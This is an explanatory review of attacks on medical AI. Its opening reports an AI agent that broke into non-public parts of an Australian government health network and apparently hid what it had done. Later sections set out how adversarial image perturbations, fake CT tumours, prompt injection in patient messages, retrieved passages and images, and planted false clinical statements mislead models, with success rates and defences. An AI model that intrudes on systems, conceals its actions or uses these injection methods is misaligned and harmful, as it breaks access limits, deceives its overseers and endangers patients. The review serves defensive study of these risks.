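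In some recent incidents involving AI and health data, nobody manipulated an AI system. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public health spending in Australia in mid-2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the agent broke into non-public parts of a government network holding information on the country's universal health programme, then appeared to conceal what it had done. Because the AI was the intruder, the main defence is ordinary network security.

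Other incidents had no attacker. In 2024, an automated note-taker from Otter joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients that an employee had put their data into an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). Bettelheim also mentions that an outsider could take over a doctor's AI assistant by prompt injection, but only as something experts consider possible.

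### Ransomware and everyday mistakes

Hospitals have publicly acknowledged harm from ransomware. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone operations and appointments. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death. One death does not show how often ransomware harms patients, but no death from a manipulated medical AI system has been confirmed.

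ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranks the dangers of health technology every year, and its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives the 2026 list. Chatbots are first because clinicians and patients rely on them although nobody has validated them for medical use. Second is "digital darkness", a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information, and AHCJ's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* lists cyberattacks among its causes. Security weaknesses in old medical devices are eighth. None of the ten entries is about deliberate manipulation of AI.

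ECRI's 2026 hazard list records expert judgement and does not measure harm. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI chooses the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily the most frequent or severe.

The chatbot mistakes that concern ECRI can happen without an attacker. Its staff asked one chatbot about electrosurgery, in which surgeons cut tissue with an electric current. They asked whether they could place the return electrode over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot incorrectly answered yes, and following this advice would have put the patient at risk of burns.

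Mistakes can also be common. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. These were test cases, so the figure indicates how much harm is possible, not how much has occurred. Jia and colleagues found that OpenEvidence tended towards caution, so the danger varies between products.

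There is some evidence that such errors reach patients. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, and 31% had seen AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. The survey was small and relied on respondents' impressions. Even so, it contains more reports of possible harm from ordinary error than the public record contains from attacks.

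On this evidence, a hospital that has not secured its logins or practised for a long outage should do those things before it pays for a red team. But many of the measures that supporters of early governance want also help with other risks. A rehearsed manual fallback is useful whether ransomware, a bad update or a hostile letter has disabled the referral tool. Removing an agent's unnecessary permissions limits the damage from its own mistakes as well as from prompt injection. Priorities are hardest to set for specialist work that mainly addresses attacks, such as testing an image reader against altered scans.

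### Rare or unnoticed

Supporters of early action reply that few reports do not necessarily mean few attacks. According to ECRI, no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong output or how often that output reaches a patient. ECRI now collects reports of AI errors, but reporting is voluntary. Under-reporting is also a wider problem in medicine, and ECRI ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its patient safety concerns for 2026.

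A hospital may also fail to recognise an attack. A clerk who sees a mild knee complaint marked as urgent will probably assume the software made a mistake, and may correct the booking without telling anyone. In ECRI's survey, 35% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a wrong or misleading AI output, and it is even harder to tell whether somebody caused one on purpose.

Some tools get no scrutiny because the security team does not know about them. Bettelheim cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells digital security and benefits from such worries, but the result is consistent with the Johns Hopkins case.

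The law also affects which incidents become public. American hospitals must notify patients when a breach exposes their records, so the public learns about leaks like the one at Johns Hopkins. Hospitals and device makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but many language-model tools are not legally devices. No general rule requires a hospital to report a manipulated summary that a nurse caught in time.

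These are good reasons to distrust a low count, but they are not evidence of hidden attacks. If missing evidence were enough, a hospital could justify spending money on any danger it was bad at detecting. The number of attacks that become public depends on three things:

public reports = attacks × share noticed × share of those reported

For example, if there were 200 attacks a year, staff recognised 5% of them and hospitals reported 10% of those, the public would hear of one. If there had been only one attack, and the hospital had noticed and reported it, the public would also hear of one. More data on each part of the equation would help to tell these situations apart:

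- **Searches of old inputs.** Hospitals could take a random sample of stored faxes and portal messages and search them for hidden instructions. If they searched 100,000 and found none, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 100,000. That assumes the search would catch every one. If it caught only half, the limit would double to about 6 in 100,000.
- **Planted tests.** With permission and safeguards for patients, a hospital could send harmless imitation attacks through its normal workflow and count how many the staff noticed. This would give an estimate of the share noticed.
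- **A duty to report.** Regulators could require hospitals and suppliers to report suspected manipulation, including attempts that did no harm, using one shared definition. Reports would need to include how many documents or scans the system had handled, because five attempts among a thousand letters mean something different from five among ten million.
- **Investigations of unexplained errors.** Specialists could examine a random sample of serious AI mistakes, with the original input and the logs, to see how many had a hostile cause.

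A current project will provide part of this. In December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had hired it to track how AI medical devices perform in American hospitals. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, and will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results in a monitoring tool. The project should greatly improve what hospitals know about ordinary error. Hospitals may learn less about attacks, because a few manipulated cases barely change an average and the project does not cover tools that aren't regulated as medical devices.

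## Whether altered images and records mislead medical AI

There is much better evidence on whether someone can fool a medical AI model than on how often anyone tries. In laboratory tests since 2018, researchers have caused otherwise accurate image models to give wrong results for most or all of their test images, often with changes too small to see. In a hospital, an attacker would first have to get access to the image, and the change would have to survive any processing by the software before the image reaches the model.

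### How an attacker computes the change

Engineers train a model by measuring its error as a number, the loss, and adjusting the model's parameters to lower it. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The simplest method, which dates from 2014, takes a single step:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the original image as a list of numbers, *x′* is the altered image and *L* is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is compared with the correct answer. The gradient, ∇*L*, gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each number in the image increases. The sign function reduces each rate to its direction, +1 or −1, and *ε* is the amount by which each number changes. Every number therefore changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the loss.

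A simple linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose the model multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *z*, and converts the score into a probability of disease:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If the average weight, ignoring plus and minus signs, is 0.001 and the attacker moves each of the image's 150,528 values by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. A score of −0.7 means a 33% probability of disease. Adding 1.5 raises the score to 0.8 and the probability to about 69%, so the model changes its classification from healthy to diseased.

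Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect on the score, because most of the changes would cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, the noise would typically move the score by about 0.004.

Real image models are not linear, so the best direction changes as the image changes. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and pulling back any value that has moved further than *ε* from the original. Most of the results below use this method, called projected gradient descent (PGD).

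### Three image classifiers in 2018

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiments that preceded the *Science* article on motives. The researchers built three models from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ordinary photographs. One model was designed to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up pictures of skin.

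For the white-box attacks, the researchers computed the image changes from the target model itself. For the black-box attacks, they trained a separate model of the same design, computed the changes from that, and tested the altered images on the target. They also tested a visible patch that an attacker computes once and can then add to any image. The table shows how often the models were right.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
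|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control, in which an ordinary medical image covered part of the picture. This caused far fewer errors, so most of the errors came from the computed pattern. Under the invisible white-box attack, the models gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught them.

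The black-box results probably overstate how well a real attacker would do, because the attacker in those tests knew the target's design, which a supplier may keep secret. But Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that nearly all the most successful published systems in medical imaging had started from the same few pretrained networks, which would make the design easier to guess.

### Heart tracings and other records

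An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line, and standard attacks leave visible marks on it. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports that one such attack, PGD, produces square steps that no heart could make. The researchers therefore designed an attack that makes smoother changes and tested it on a model that sorts short recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise.

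Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the model in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020) misread 74% of the altered electrocardiograms, while two clinicians mislabelled 1.4%. In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists gave altered tracings the same labels as the originals, but the classifier got them wrong.

A clinician who looked at such a tracing would therefore usually read it correctly. The attack is more dangerous when no one reviews the tracing, for example if an insurer's software checks it automatically.

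These results do not apply directly to risk scores, which have far fewer inputs to alter. Finlayson and colleagues expected similar attacks on billing codes and medical text, but they tested only images.

### False tumours in CT scans

A doctor still reads an ordinary adversarial example correctly. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) created scans that could mislead doctors as well as AI. They trained one generative network to draw lung tumours and another to draw tissue without them. Their software cuts a small block out of a three-dimensional chest scan and uses one of the networks to fill the gap to match the surrounding anatomy.

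Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers had inserted tumours into 30 of the scans, removed tumours from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. They then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of which were fakes. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Type of tampering | Before the warning | After the warning |
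|---|---|---|
| Tumour inserted | 99% | 60% or 70% |
| Tumour removed | 94% or 96% | 87% or 90% |

Where the table has two figures, the first comes from the paper's introduction and the second from its results section. The paper's count of individual scans gives a lower figure for removals before the warning. In that count, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%), so the warning may have made no difference to how often they missed removed tumours.

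The warning did help with inserted ones, partly because one radiologist noticed a pattern that gave several away. But the radiologists also raised many false alarms. Each saw only ten fake scans after the warning, so these percentages are rough.

A lung cancer model that had won a $1 million competition did no better than the radiologists on the altered scans. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with inserted tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. Making the model resistant to invisible noise would not solve this problem, because the altered scan shows a tumour, or healthy tissue, where the attacker put it.

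Less realistic fakes were easier to detect. When the researchers used software to paste real tumours from other scans into healthy ones, one of the radiologists recognised all ten altered scans as fake, but also judged three of ten genuine scans to be fake.

### Pathology models and newer systems

Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, increasingly as digital images. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared two kinds of model that identify the type of a kidney cancer. They tested a convolutional network, which combines small local features of an image, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into squares and learns how they relate.

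The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both models scored about 0.96 on unaltered images. The strongest of three invisible attacks lowered the convolutional network's score to 0.429, but the transformer's only to 0.827. The researchers concluded that laboratories should prefer transformers for their built-in protection.

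Newer results make that advice look too optimistic. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked seven current foundation models, all transformers. A foundation model is a large model that learns general features from huge numbers of images, here up to millions of slides, and that developers then adapt to particular tasks.

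The researchers computed one faint noise pattern from a single model, UNI2-h, and added it to every test image. The models had to sort small pieces of tissue into nine types, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time if the types were equally common.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy with the noise pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, the source of the pattern | 97.4% | 12.3% |
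| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-Gigapath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

The pattern also worked on sets of images the researchers had not used to compute it, and on two convolutional networks. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, much as one would expect from the linear example.

The size of the change to the images helps reconcile the two pathology studies. Wang and colleagues allowed much larger changes to each pixel than those in the attacks that the transformer had resisted in 2022. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried a change close to the limit of what people notice, most of their attacks succeeded against the transformer more than half the time. Transformers seem better at resisting very small changes, but attackers can make larger ones.

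Attacks that cause errors on images of small pieces of tissue have less effect on diagnoses. Wang and colleagues also attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides, with a pattern computed from the model it uses to read images. Its accuracy in predicting whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which affects treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but its accuracy over all diagnostic tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. SlideChat was wrong almost half the time even without an attack, so it is a poor guide to products in clinical use.

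SlideChat is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and replies in words. Such models may obey text hidden in a picture, a form of prompt injection, but changes to the pixels can also mislead them without any text. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested such models on a collection of more than 88,000 questions about eight kinds of medical image. Ordinary versions answered 95% of questions correctly, but only about 25% under a PGD attack.

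Other researchers have recently looked for image changes that resemble real differences between patients. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to alter X-rays in plausible ways, and reports clinically important differences between how people and models interpret the altered images. A model could therefore pass a test against pixel noise and still be easily misled by a realistic altered X-ray.

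### What an attacker would need in a hospital

The attacker first needs access to the image between the scanner and the model. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues tested this at a hospital, with the hospital's consent. They entered the radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to attach a small device to the CT scanner's network connection. They intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital's system had sent without effective encryption. The supplier of the image archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them encrypting this traffic was "not common practice".

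This test shows that access was possible at one hospital several years ago, but someone had to enter the building to get it. A provider that sends its own images to an insurer already has access to them.

Not knowing how the model works is less of an obstacle for an attacker. *When Background Matters* (2026), a study of black-box attacks on medical vision-language models, assumes that the attacker can see only the target's answers but can practise on openly available models. This is realistic, since anyone can download many such models. The gap between 12% and 49% in the pathology results suggests that these attacks can still be much less effective on an unfamiliar model. An attacker who cannot query the hospital's system will not know in advance how well an attack will work.

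Compression and resizing may weaken an attack further. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can average out fine noise, and some forms of compression discard fine detail. Finlayson et al. and Wang et al. fed altered images directly into their models, so their figures do not account for this possible weakening.

These steps are not a dependable defence either. An attacker who knows them can account for them when calculating the alteration, and hospitals capture and process images in highly standardised ways. Mirsky and colleagues add that hospitals usually do not compress CT and MRI scans. An inserted tumour would probably survive compression anyway, because it is large enough for a radiologist to see.

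Wang and colleagues added their pattern to each piece of tissue after software had cut up the large slides. An attacker who altered a whole slide in an archive would also have to predict where the software would cut, and the pattern might work less well if the guess was wrong.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it is learning and train it to give the right answer anyway. One version, which *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies to medical pictures, minimises this loss:

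total loss = *E*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + *β* · *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + *δ*))

The first term is the ordinary error on the original image *x*, whose correct label is *y*. The second measures how far the model's prediction moves when an attacker adds the change *δ*. The number *β* sets the weight of the second term. A high value makes the model rely less on details that an attacker could easily alter, but some of those details help with diagnosis, so accuracy on ordinary images can fall.

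The table gives the AUC that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured on unaltered images and under their strongest invisible PGD attack.

| Model and task | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, kidney cancer | 0.960 | 0.429 | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, kidney cancer | 0.958 | 0.827 | 0.938 | 0.906 |
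| Convolutional network, stomach cancer | 0.782 | 0.000 | 0.754 | 0.595 |

For the kidney task, this trade-off looks worthwhile, at least for the convolutional network. In the stomach task, the trained model performed much better under attack than before, but still not much better than guessing.

The protection also depended on the type of attack. Adversarial training cut the success rate of the strongest invisible PGD attack on the convolutional network from 50% to 7%. AdvDrop, another attack, succeeded on 56% to 69% of images before the training, depending on its strength, and on 69% to 76% afterwards. The researchers concluded that the defence requires precise knowledge of the attack a model will face, which a supplier is unlikely to have.

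Pramana and colleagues combined adversarial training with randomised smoothing, which guarantees some resistance to changes below a certain size. Their protected model answered 84.45% of questions correctly under attack. A buyer would also need to know how it compares with the best ordinary model on unaltered images.

Developers often leave out that comparison, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of general image models. If a robust model is 84% accurate on ordinary pictures, the customer cannot tell whether making it robust lowered its accuracy by two percentage points or ten. A hospital needs this figure because any loss of accuracy applies to every patient, while robustness helps only if somebody attacks.

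### Checks on the input

Software can also try to clean or reject a suspicious image before the model processes it. Wang and colleagues found that blurring the image largely removed the effect of their noise pattern. But the blur also removed fine detail that pathologists need, and the researchers considered the loss clinically unacceptable. When they computed a new pattern to account for the blur, accuracy fell sharply again in all seven models.

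They had more success with a detector, a separate network trained to recognise their patterns. The smaller of two versions caught 99.66% of altered images and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. Even that rate of false alarms could burden a laboratory. If it checked 10,000 images and one was altered, the detector would probably catch it but would also flag about 131 clean ones. The larger version would flag about 48. The detector had learned from this family of attacks, so an attacker who used another method, or designed a pattern to evade it, might get past it more often.

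One defence adds extra trained parameters to each model. It barely affected accuracy on clean images, but when the models were attacked, it lowered Prov-Gigapath's accuracy from 48.7% to 10.0% and raised UNI2-h's only from 12.3% to 14.4%. A supplier that adds a defence therefore has to test the whole product again.

### Signing the image at capture

A digital signature can reveal that an image has been altered without having to recognise the type of attack. The scanner computes the kind of fingerprint that the *Science* article proposed and signs it with a secret key stored in the machine. The viewing software checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the image, and an attacker cannot produce a new valid signature without the secret key.

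Digital signatures work equally well against invisible noise and a realistic false tumour, and they do not reduce the model's accuracy. Mirsky and colleagues called them the best way to detect their attack. DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, already supported signatures in 2019, but the researchers had not seen a hospital archive that used them. They warned that hospitals must make sure the radiologists' software checks the signature.

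The signature check has to come before any resizing or compression, because even harmless changes break the signature. The AI system should also check the signature, since it may process the scan before a radiologist opens it. An intruder who controls the scanner or steals its signing key can still sign a false image.

Like the fingerprint alone, a signature does not protect against tampering before capture. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that an eye doctor could fix a computed patch to the camera lens, so that every picture showed disease. The camera would sign the misleading picture as genuine. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), researchers used ordinary hardware to interfere with the physical signal behind a heart tracing and made a classifier misread the rhythm. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could build a noise pattern into glass slides,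 though this would take specialised manufacturing.

A hospital that adopts signing will still receive unsigned scans from older machines and other clinics. If it rejects them, some patients will have to repeat a scan, which often exposes them to more radiation. If it accepts them without question, an attacker can remove the signature. A workable compromise would be to accept unsigned scans but have a radiologist read them without the AI, although a convincing false tumour could still fool the radiologist.

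## Whether hostile text misleads medical language models

A digital signature does not protect against hostile text written by the document's own author, who could be a patient or a dishonest referrer. Since 2024, researchers have used such text to make language models miss cancers, recommend dangerous drugs and abandon correct diagnoses. Their attacks often succeeded more than half the time, but nearly all the researchers tested models on their own rather than the finished products that hospitals buy.

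### Instructions and false statements

A language model reads its instructions and its material as one text, so the comment box of a form or the description stored with an X-ray can carry a command, just as a referral letter can. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that ordinary database tampering can become a prompt injection, because software later builds the model's input from the stored data.

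Vision-language models can also follow instructions written in an image, because they convert images into the same kind of internal numbers they use for words.

Hostile text can contain a command or a false statement. One false note might tell the model to leave a penicillin allergy out of its summary, while another might state that a specialist has ruled the allergy out. In the first case the model follows an instruction its user never gave, while in the second it does what the user asked but relies on false information. Researchers often call both prompt injection, but the defences differ. Designs that stop outside text from choosing an agent's actions do little about a false statement in a summary.

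### Altered messages to a chatbot

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations in which a patient describes a complaint and asks for treatment. They wrote 12 scenarios and tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). They ran each scenario on each model three times with hostile text added to one of the patient's messages and three times without it, producing 108 manipulated conversations and 108 controls.

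The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini recommended it in every manipulated conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku did in 30 of 36. The unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the manipulated conversations when the patient asked a follow-up question.

The paper reports a success rate of 33 out of 36 (91.7%) for scenarios with extremely high potential harm, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman, and 42 out of 45 for the next category down. These results appear to be swapped, because the paper lists five scenarios in the most dangerous category, which makes 45 conversations, and only four in the next. The refusals it describes also fit this explanation. If so, the correct rate for the most dangerous scenarios is 42 out of 45 (93.3%), and the conclusion stays the same.

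Lee and colleagues also tested the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of 2025, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four times, so the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 conversations. None of the 15 control conversations produced the recommendation.

In this second experiment, code in the patient's browser, of the kind a malicious extension might contain, changed the patient's message before it left the device. The company running the model received the altered message as if the patient had typed all of it.

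An attacker therefore needs control of the browser or of some software between the user and the model. Such an attacker could often change the reply on the screen without manipulating the model. A hospital can decide which extensions its staff may install, but it has no such control over a patient's phone. The experiment is a better guide to the risk for a patient chatbot than to the risk from a faxed letter, where the hostile text is in the document the model reads.

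The researchers also tested general-purpose models without a clinician or the extra checks a medical product might have. A system that can only renew medicines from an approved list, as Doctronic describes its Utah service, could not issue thalidomide whatever the model wrote, but a chatbot that only gives advice has no such barrier.

### Hostile text in retrieved documents

Many medical AI assistants search a library of guidelines or papers and pass the relevant passages to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) compared attacks in the user's question with attacks in the retrieved passages. They tested 13 openly available models, most released in 2023 or 2024, on 131 attacks, roughly half of each kind. Another model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4.

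Without a defence, attacks in the question led to severe harm, graded 3 or 4, in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks in the retrieved passages did so in 2% to 64%. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the rate was 65.7% for attacks in the question and 7.8% for attacks in the passages. The two kinds of attack were tested on different medical questions, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is large.

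Including moderate harm raises the rates for retrieved passages to between 53% and 92%. Further training on medical text did not make models safer. The six medical models produced severe harm from retrieved passages in 22% to 64% of cases, compared with 2% to 38% for the seven general models.

The true rates may be lower, because the researchers counted an answer as harmful whenever the grading model returned an unusable grade, which happened in about 27% of cases. They also included a hostile document among the passages every time. In a hospital, an attacker would first have to get the document into the library, and the software would then have to select it for the right question.

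### Writing in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe each image, and in 594 attacks they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the typed question, in the image itself or in the image before it.

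| Model | Cancers missed in unaltered images | Cancers missed with the hostile instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or small hostile text, which a person could easily miss, worked about as well against GPT-4o and Reka Core as clearly visible text. Faint text worked less well against the two Claude models.

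The researchers then tried three defences: an instruction to behave ethically, a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content, and both together. None of them helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The ethical instruction lowered the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

These models missed many cancers even without an attack and sometimes failed to recognise the organ, so no hospital should have relied on them to read scans. The image-reading tools hospitals use are mostly predictive models that return findings of a fixed type and cannot take written instructions. The study applies more directly to a doctor who uploads a scan to a general assistant, or to newer products that write whole reports from images.

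*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for somewhat newer models. It tested four models on 100 short surgical clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 80%. Misleading text in the typed input lowered this to 45%, and a misleading caption throughout the clip lowered it to 50%. When the caption appeared only at the start, accuracy was still 71%. A hospital would therefore be safer if its software compared answers from different parts of a video, although an attacker who controls the whole feed could defeat that.

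In a smaller test on bleeding, the researchers asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The false caption made these assessments wrong too, so a doctor who checked the model's reasoning could find a consistent description of something that was not in the video.

### Pen marks that mislead without an attacker

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for instance to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues tested whether such notes influence Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models had to use 42 slides to judge a tumour's stage, count affected lymph nodes and identify a mutation. Each slide appeared in three versions, with a correct label, a false label and no label.

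Without labels, the models were right 52% of the time about stage, 31% about lymph nodes and 64% about mutations. With false labels, all three models scored 0%. With correct labels, they scored between 84% and 100%, so they seem to have copied the label and largely ignored the tissue.

A less direct clue had almost the same effect. The researchers invented a prostate cancer centre and an ovarian cancer centre and put their logos on slides of both cancers. The models named the right organ at least 90% of the time when the logo matched the cancer, and at most 9% of the time when it did not. Across all 3,888 observations in the study, telling the models to look only at the tissue made no significant difference.

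These conditions exist in ordinary hospitals, unlike those required for most of the attacks in this field. Five German pathology institutes each checked at least 100 random cases and found marks on an average of 18.1% of slides. Two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

A pathologist's note is usually right, so a model that copies it will often give the correct answer. The hospital may then mistake that answer for a second opinion. If the stage written on the slide is wrong, the model will appear to confirm it. Software could crop the written label from the image before the model processes it, but 44.7% of the marked slides had marks around regions of the tissue, and these marks are harder to remove.

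### False details in patients' notes

Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 case descriptions, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and gave them to six models. They counted an error when a model discussed the invented detail as if it were real.

Under normal conditions, the six models accepted invented medical terms as real in 66% of cases on average. A short caution in the prompt lowered the average to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. The caution is easy to add, so a supplier has little reason to leave it out, but it does not reliably prevent the problem. The invented terms contained no instruction, so a transcription error in a real note could have the same effect.

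Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to the summary in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, they gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts based on real discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios approved by clinicians. The researchers inserted false advice into the discharge notes.

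When the prompt presented the false claim without any added argument, the models accepted it about 32% of the time. The rate was nearly half for discharge notes and about 9% for social media posts. The high rate for discharge notes is a concern for hospitals because summarising tools mostly read text in that style. However, people outside the hospital can rarely write in that part of the record, so a false claim is more likely to come from a dishonest employee, a forged letter from another hospital or an honest mistake that staff copy from one note to the next.

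*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one false sentence changes a model's correct answer. The study used 10,932 medical questions, mostly from examinations, and 11 model versions, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each version answered the original question, then the same question with an added sentence supporting a wrong answer.

Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been correct, 51.5% became wrong, and most of these changed to the answer that the false sentence supported. The source named in the sentence made a large difference:

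| Apparent source of the false sentence | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure | 69.5% |
| No source, stated as fact | 65.2% |
| The patient's own belief or claim | 18.5% |

Invented exceptions to a medical rule were especially effective, at 64.1%. When the question also came with a true statement supporting the right answer, only 18.7% of correct answers became wrong, even though the text contained a false statement for every other option. This test may be closer to hospital conditions than the one with a single false sentence, because a real patient record usually holds some evidence against a false note.

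A panel of 14 clinicians, medical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the answers that models gave after reading a false sentence. They judged 34 to be wrong in a way that could cause serious harm, and only 5 were correct and rejected the false sentence. The panel separately checked the questions and judged that the original answer remained correct in 84.3% of cases after the false sentence was added. In some of the remaining cases, it may have been reasonable for the model to change its answer. The study had no comparison group of doctors, who might also follow an official-looking guideline.

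### Why the defences differ

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) directly compared hostile text that gives a model an instruction with hostile text that tries to persuade it. They used 591 examination questions, with two attacks of the first kind and six of the second. They tested both single models and teams, in which several copies of a model take different clinical roles, discuss the case and agree on an answer.

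Using a team of models instead of one did not reliably protect against false text. With Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks changed 28.7% of a single model's correct answers to the attacker's choice, compared with 26.8% and 21.7% for two kinds of team. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was higher for a team (60.9%) than for the single model (52.2%). The team members all read the same altered record, so they tended to make the same mistake and then agree with each other.

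Sakib and colleagues tried seven existing defences, including warnings in the prompt, software that detects injections and a model trained to resist them. Two of the attacks gave instructions, and for one of the teams, the best defence against each attack stopped it. But a note that attributed the wrong answer to a group of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against the most effective defence. A detector that looks for commands will find nothing suspicious in such a note, since real records are full of specialists' opinions.

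The researchers then asked the same models the narrower question of whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported the added text. The models rejected the text in 84% to 89% of the cases where it had misled them. They apparently had enough medical knowledge to recognise the falsehood but did not use that knowledge when answering the main question.

The defence that Sakib and colleagues built on this result works in four steps:

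1. A model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as a temperature or a blood result, and judgements, such as a diagnosis or a recommendation.
2. It checks whether any of the judgements supports the answer the system has given.
3. If one does, a model compares every judgement with the findings alone.
4. Software removes the judgements that the findings do not support, and the system answers again.

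The defence lowered the attacks' success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and accuracy on unaltered records fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points. It worked less well against the attacks from *MPIB*, where the systems write free-text advice and 12% to 20% of answers were still harmful, compared with 27% to 33% without the defence.

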